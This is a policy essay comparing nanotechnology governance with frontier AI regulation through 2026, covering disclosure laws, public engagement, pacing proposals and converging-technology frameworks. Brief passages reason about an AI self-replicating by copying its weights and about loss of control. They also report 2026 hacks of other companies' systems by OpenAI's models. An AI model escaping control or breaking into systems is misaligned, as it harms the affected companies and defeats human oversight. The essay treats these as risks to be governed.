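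Rivalry between governments has certainly made AI more prominent, but it explains less well why people treat AI as a danger, because competing governments usually want to go faster. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the removal of what he considered barriers to American leadership in AI, and in December he tried to curb state AI laws for much the same reason. Governments also competed over nanotechnology budgets in the 2000s without making nanotechnology a leading security concern, and they now compete over quantum computing, which gets much less attention than AI.

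Rivalry can draw attention to particular risks. Boulanin and colleagues write that work on responsible AI long focused on social harms such as discrimination and job losses, while most people considered international security a matter for military AI. They think this changed over about five years because of generative AI, fears about the many elections of 2024, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and the change of leadership in the United States. These developments came so close together that nobody can separate their effects with much confidence.

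### Which explanations account for AI's prominence

Wide use is the best-supported explanation for AI's prominence since 2016, and especially since 2022. It fits the dates of the ethics conferences, the legislation and the second jump in news coverage. But wide use alone is not enough, since millions of people use sunscreen that contains nanoparticles and rarely discuss the technology. ChatGPT let people try AI on their own work and watch it improve from one version to the next, which gave them some reason to wonder how capable it would become.

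AI's distinctive hazard is a well-supported explanation of why loss of control became a research subject with its own methods, but not of when it did. Advocacy helps explain the timing, and the two explanations are compatible, because advocates needed an argument and someone had to develop it. The strategic contest is also compatible with wide use as an explanation, and is probably partly a result of it, since states compete harder over a technology that works. AI's generality explains little that its wide use doesn't already explain.

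How much any one cause mattered is still conjecture. Nobody knows whether governments would have held a summit on frontier AI in 2023 if Open Philanthropy had spent its money on something else. They might have held one a year or two later, or one mostly about jobs and disinformation. No sound study compares funding, news coverage and legislation across all these technologies, so comparisons rest on a few cases and on counts made for other purposes.

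### Joy's criteria and present frontier AI

When Joy put robotics in his trio in 2000, it met only one of his criteria, and only in part. Frontier AI now meets more of them, but some apply only after a company has finished training a model.

Joy was most clearly right about companies. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, compared with about $20.4 billion in public contracts and grants over the twelve years to 2024.

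Joy has so far been wrong to think that knowledge alone would be enough. Even a training run at the EU's threshold for systemic risk takes thousands of fast chips. The equipment for such runs is concentrated in a few countries, and companies own most of it. In this respect, advanced chips resemble enriched uranium, which he had contrasted with the new technologies because people could not simply copy it.

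A finished model is easy to copy. It consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model requires enough chips to hold it, about thirteen with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which can be rented by the hour. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and the best published models are only months behind the best private ones. The need for large facilities therefore delays the spread of a given ability more than it prevents it.

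Self-replication applies to AI only in a limited sense, because a program could copy its own weights but not the chips needed to run them. If the world had 13 million suitable chips and each copy needed 13, there could be at most a million copies, or about 20 doublings. In Kurzweil's grey goo scenario, the replicators double 130 times because they build their own hardware from the material they consume. An AI system that controlled chip factories would not face the same limit, but it would first need a great deal of power over the physical world.

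The most uncertain of Joy's criteria is whether a small group could use AI to cause mass destruction. Boulanin and colleagues asked a panel of experts about generative AI. More than half thought it had introduced new threats in the digital and political domains, but only 3 of 11 thought so about the physical domain. The panel was too small to settle much, and the report came out in November 2025, before the models of 2026.

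The danger of losing control does not fit well with Joy's picture of danger from small groups. It would probably appear first in the largest and best-funded laboratories, because they have the most capable systems. By his criteria, a published model resembles an engineered germ in many ways, because its makers cannot take it back. A frontier training run is closer to a nuclear programme, because it needs scarce materials and large sites, and few organisations can attempt it.

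## What the bundled era teaches about governing AI

Frontier AI costs far more to build than a nanomaterial, and a finished model is far easier to copy, so rules that suited nanomaterials may not suit AI. But most of the lessons people draw from that period are about companies, officials and the public, who have probably changed less since the 2000s than the technologies have.

### Voluntary disclosure

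One proposed lesson is that companies will not tell regulators enough unless the law requires it. The evidence comes from Britain and the United States, which both first asked companies to report voluntarily.

In September 2006 Defra, the British environment department, invited companies and researchers to submit what they knew about the engineered nanomaterials they made or used. Defra had so little evidence that it could not easily tell how far existing controls covered these materials or what new ones it might need. It had earlier sent its plan for the scheme to more than 120 organisations and received 37 replies. The scheme itself received nine submissions by the end of 2007, seven from industry and two from universities. Technology Law Source (2008), a legal blog, reported that none arrived in the next quarter. The UK Government (2009), replying to a Royal Commission that had studied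 nanomaterials, put the final total at 13, about a third of the number of replies to the plan.

The Royal Commission wanted compulsory reporting and a legal duty to report any reasonable suspicion that a material was dangerous, with some protection from prosecution for companies that did so. The government agreed that such early information would be very useful but declined to legislate for it. It leaned towards a simpler reporting scheme, possibly voluntary again, and said it would reconsider making reporting compulsory if industry did not respond.

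The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its own scheme in January 2008 and worked harder at recruitment, approaching more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. According to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 29 companies and associations had described 123 materials by that December. The agency also invited companies to sponsor new safety tests, and four agreed.

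To find out what was missing, the EPA compared the submissions with a trade database and an inventory of consumer products. It estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. The submissions covered a larger share of the underlying chemicals, each of which can come in many sizes and shapes. The EPA identified 91 chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form, and the submissions covered 28 of them. But for 13 of those 28, they described only research material. These figures are rough because neither the database nor the inventory was designed for this purpose, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

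The EPA learned how companies handled their materials and which ones were still in the laboratory. It also found several companies that should already have filed legal notices for their nanotubes or fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules). But few submissions included toxicity studies, and many companies marked information as confidential. The EPA called the programme successful so far, but conceded that most companies "are not inclined to voluntarily test" their materials. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009) judged the same numbers less favourably. The EPA issued its compulsory reporting rule in 2017, nine years after the voluntary scheme began.

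AI developers have been much more willing to publish something. Twelve released safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit, and so few companies train frontier models that anyone can see which ones have not. It is harder to tell how much the frameworks commit them to. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of these frameworks and checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision. The accounts failed to identify 64% of the changes by a strict standard, and 30% by a looser one that let a company mention the commitment without explaining how it had changed.

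Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. A language model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off. Anthropic avoids hiding weakened commitments in its recent revisions by publishing a marked-up copy that shows every change, though readers still have to work out which changes matter.

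Disclosure about the models themselves is also uneven. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though new criteria and newly added companies may explain part of the fall. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports and six whose reports the researchers had to write. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chose to prioritise transparency, as one would expect when disclosure is voluntary.

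Governments gave up on purely voluntary disclosure sooner this time. California's SB 53 took effect about twenty months after the Seoul promises. Cal OES, the state agency that receives the reports, explains in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* that some developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent enough or sufficient to protect the public. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states with such laws. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while officials check their claims, and hope it will produce the evidence that later laws need, as Defra hoped to do in 2006.

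An early dispute concerns the part that California left to the companies. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires and promised in it to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges at least three violations. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies, and it did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

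The law also leaves out some incidents that officials would want to know about. Developers have to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025), but an AI system can break into another company's computers without injuring anyone. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law missed a 2026 hack by OpenAI's models, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the state should have had rules for it. In August 2026, OpenAI itself asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026).

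The EPA could tell from catalogues that its scheme had failed to reach most materials. No catalogue lists the models that a company uses only internally, for instance to automate its own research. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers should report such models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and oversight. California and New York already require developers to address the risks of internal use, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes both laws as minimal, leaving companies wide discretion over what to include.

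Regulators of both nanomaterials and frontier AI therefore need a source of information that the companies do not control. Getting companies to take part in disclosure was the main difficulty with nanomaterials but is a minor one with frontier AI.

### Early research and public engagement

Andrew Maynard is the most persistent advocate of applying nanotechnology's lessons to AI. In a 2015 article reposted by IEET, he wrote that the international effort to govern emerging technologies was considerable but far from sufficient. In 2023, he and Sean Dudley argued in *Nature Nanotechnology* that developers of AI and other advanced technologies should learn from how the nanotechnology community involved social scientists, toxicologists, policy makers and campaigners early on.

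Nanotechnology never met the kind of public backlash that genetically modified crops did, but that is weak evidence that early engagement works. Hardly anyone outside the field took part in the engagement, and most people seldom thought about nanotechnology. Also, nothing went wrong with a nanomaterial on a scale that would have tested public trust.

There is better evidence about whether officials used what they heard. In October 2006, two years after the British academies' own report, the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Response to CST two-year review of progress on Government actions* (2006) reviewed the government's public dialogues. It welcomed some progress but asked for policy makers to help set the aims of each dialogue, and for a way to ensure that the results counted in policy. In 2009, five years after the academies' report, the UK Government accepted the Royal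 Commission's advice to replace one-off projects with continuous engagement, but it was still exploring how to do that. The American centres had a similar experience, gaining knowledge and trained people but little say over budgets or rules.

The exceptions occurred when an organisation with a decision to make was waiting for the answer. In 2008 Britain's engineering research council asked members of the public about medical uses of nanotechnology before it chose what to fund, and it used their answers in the choice. Toxicologists had influence too. In spring 2009, the year after the mouse study of carbon nanotubes, the British workplace safety regulator recommended strict controls on handling the nanotubes. The citizens who discussed human enhancement in Arizona and five other states had no such decision-making organisation to report to.

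Starting early thus gave people knowledge, and sometimes influence when somebody had the power and a reason to act on that knowledge. With AI, advice can also have an effect late in development or even after release, because a developer can change how a model behaves within weeks. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. No citizens' panel on nanotechnology came that close to shaping a product. But Anthropic decided what to ask and what to do with the answers, and nothing obliged it to use them in the models it sold.

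The larger difference is that AI changes faster. The American centres had about ten years, during which their subject changed fairly slowly. A panel that spends a year discussing AI agents may report on systems that nobody uses any more. It would do better to discuss matters that change less, such as which decisions people want to keep for themselves.

Some scholars distrust comparisons between AI and earlier technologies. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who in 2023 catalogued dozens of analogies used in AI policy, warned that they can bring in unexamined assumptions. Nanotechnology is a fairly poor analogy for AI's hazards, since no nanomaterial can take over a task or resist correction. It is a better guide to how research funders and ministries behave, because in many countries the same organisations deal with both technologies.

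### Relinquishment and the 2026 proposals

Joy wanted people to give up certain kinds of research permanently. The proposals of 2026 are more modest, but they come from people who build the technology. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The first count, reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), later rose to 1,171.

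The signatories think that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone can understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask for a slowdown now. They argue that society may need more time, that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together.

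Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more specific in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). He outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

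| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would impose it | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | The pursuit of dangerous knowledge in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | States by agreement, and scientists by oath | Inspection of company laboratories and networks; scientists reporting colleagues |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The speed of automated AI development, if this becomes necessary | An international effort with US support | With tools that still have to be developed |
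| Amodei, November 2026 | Risky training, and how soon a much stronger model helps build its successor | Government, under a new law | Outside tests and evaluators inside companies |

Joy's plan had the hardest verification problem, since his inspectors would have been looking for ideas. Inspectors of frontier AI could start with large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and contain chips from a few suppliers. That would help them find a big training run, but it would help much less with Amodei's waiting period, because the same chips can serve customers and run research experiments on the same day. To check that a company was not using its new model for research, an evaluator would need to see internal records and trust that they were complete.

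Kurzweil and More objected that relinquishment would deny treatment to millions of sick people, perhaps for ever. A wait of two or three months delays only the benefits that depend on the next model, and by about that long. It also achieves less than relinquishment would, because sixty days may be enough to test a model and fix some faults, but probably not to solve a research problem that has been open for years.

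The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 and the flu researchers' pause of 2012 show that a pause can hold without inspectors. But the biologists involved mostly depended on public funders and had no products to sell, whereas AI companies have investors and rivals.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. In "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'", the AI Futures Project (December 2026) estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is roughly right, the signatories are correct that a company achieves little by slowing down alone. In 2000, Max More made the same point about countries, though he concluded that open societies should hurry.

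The main political objection is that such plans protect the companies already in the lead. Axios reports in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. The charge is plausible for some parts of the plan. Assessments and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and an established company can help write the tests that a newcomer must pass.

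It is harder to say whom the waiting period would favour, because that depends on which models it covers. If it applied only to models well beyond everyone else's best, it would hold back the leader and let rivals catch up. If it applied to any company that reached a fixed level of capability, each would have to wait in turn and the leader would keep its lead. Critics and supporters could settle part of their disagreement by asking which rule is intended. A commercial motive is a reason to read the details closely, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real, just as Smalley's worry over funding didn't show whether his chemistry was right.

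### One framework or several

Some scholars want to bring back joint governance of emerging technologies. Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich and Marcello Ienca of the Technical University of Munich and EPFL made the fullest recent case. In *Why converging technologies need converging international regulation* (2024), they argue that AI, gene editing, nanotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics are merging, and that laws written for one field or technology will increasingly fail. Their examples include pills that contain sensors and brain implants whose signals an AI system interprets.

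Helbing and Ienca give three reasons. First, most laws cover a single domain, such as medical devices, or a single technology, such as AI, while the new products combine several. Second, the official risk categories are too narrow. Regulators check a brain implant for infection and bleeding, for example, but not for effects on the patient's sense of identity. Third, the binding laws are national or European, but the effects are global. They make ten recommendations, including extending the Biological Weapons Convention to cover combined biological and digital technologies and punishing the hacking of a body at least as severely as the hacking of infrastructure. They also suggest considering a new international organisation for converging technologies.

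Only the first of these reasons depends on convergence. A medical regulator can add identity to the list of things it checks without also regulating AI. Many single technologies lack global rules, and a treaty covering several at once would give negotiators more to disagree about. Helbing and Ienca also cite medical technology as a success others should learn from, but that success is mostly the work of specialist regulators. They admit that many of the uses they discuss are still in development, so part of their argument is open to Nordmann's old complaint about treating an "if" as a "then".

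The argument for specialist regulators is that they need expertise to recognize harm. A single agency for nanotubes and autopilots would still have to employ toxicologists for one and aviation inspectors for the other, in separate departments. Specialist agencies also already have legal powers, and people know whom to blame when one fails. The British government relied on this reasoning in its AI white paper of March 2023, which gave existing regulators five common principles to apply and proposed a central team to look for gaps. The weakness of this approach is that each regulator can reasonably assume that another is responsible for a new combination of technologies.

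The OECD takes a position between these. Its *Emerging technology governance* (2023) recommends a common framework because emerging technologies share certain features, such as uncertain paths of development and possible problems of public trust. The framework consists mainly of procedures, including technology assessment, public engagement, and standards or codes that officials can revise quickly. The OECD rejects a one-size-fits-all approach and expects the rules for nanomaterials to differ from those for digital platforms or synthetic biology.

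The OECD's *Technology convergence* (2025) is mostly about encouraging fields to combine, though it notes that there is still limited evidence on which to base policy. One of its examples is Israel's programme to combine biology, engineering and computing, with about $400 million in planned public funding over a decade. The programme works with the health ministry to guide companies through the approval of complex health and food products, which leaves judgements about safety largely with a specialist.

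Collingridge's argument supports something close to this. Officials can learn from a class of similar decisions, such as when to make reporting compulsory, even if the hazards have little in common, though they cannot learn how to test a language model from work on nanotubes.

### An example from biology

AI-assisted design of biological agents is a good test of these arrangements because it actually combines fields. A researcher might use an AI model to design a protein, order the DNA for it from a supplier, and produce it in a laboratory. The purpose is nearly always legitimate, such as developing a new medicine, but someone could follow the same steps to make something harmful. The OECD notes that different rules already apply to the research, the use of AI in it, and the safety of the final product.

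| Arrangement | Who would be responsible | What could fall between |
|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | AI officials for the model, biosecurity officials for DNA orders, biosafety officials and funders for the laboratory | Small design tools that AI laws do not reach; warnings that one office does not pass on |
| One joint regulator | The same body at every step | Similar work done without AI, if the law defines the body's job by the combination; hazards that its generalists do not recognise |
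| Specialists with a coordinating office | The same specialists, with one office responsible for the hand-offs | Gaps that the office can see but nobody has the legal power to close |

Separate specialists would probably handle the best-known systems adequately. A large general-purpose model falls under the European and Californian rules, which include biological weapons among the risks they list. A small model that a university trains only on biological data may be more useful for biological design, but it can fall far below the computing thresholds in those rules. Biosecurity officials might not cover it either, because it is software and their lists are of germs. Privately funded American laboratories are another gap.

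DNA suppliers present a problem at the boundary between fields. Their screening software traditionally looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, so it may miss a new design that resembles none of them. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers confirmed this weakness in *Science*. The team had already worked with screening companies and biosecurity experts on a correction, which improved detection but still missed some designs.

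People from both fields fixed much of the problem without a joint regulator, but they did so because a company happened to look for it. No office was responsible for checking whether progress in AI had weakened a safeguard in biology. A joint regulator would have had that job. A coordinating office could have done it at much lower cost, provided that it could require the specialists to answer its questions and could ask legislators for new powers when none of the specialists had the power to act.
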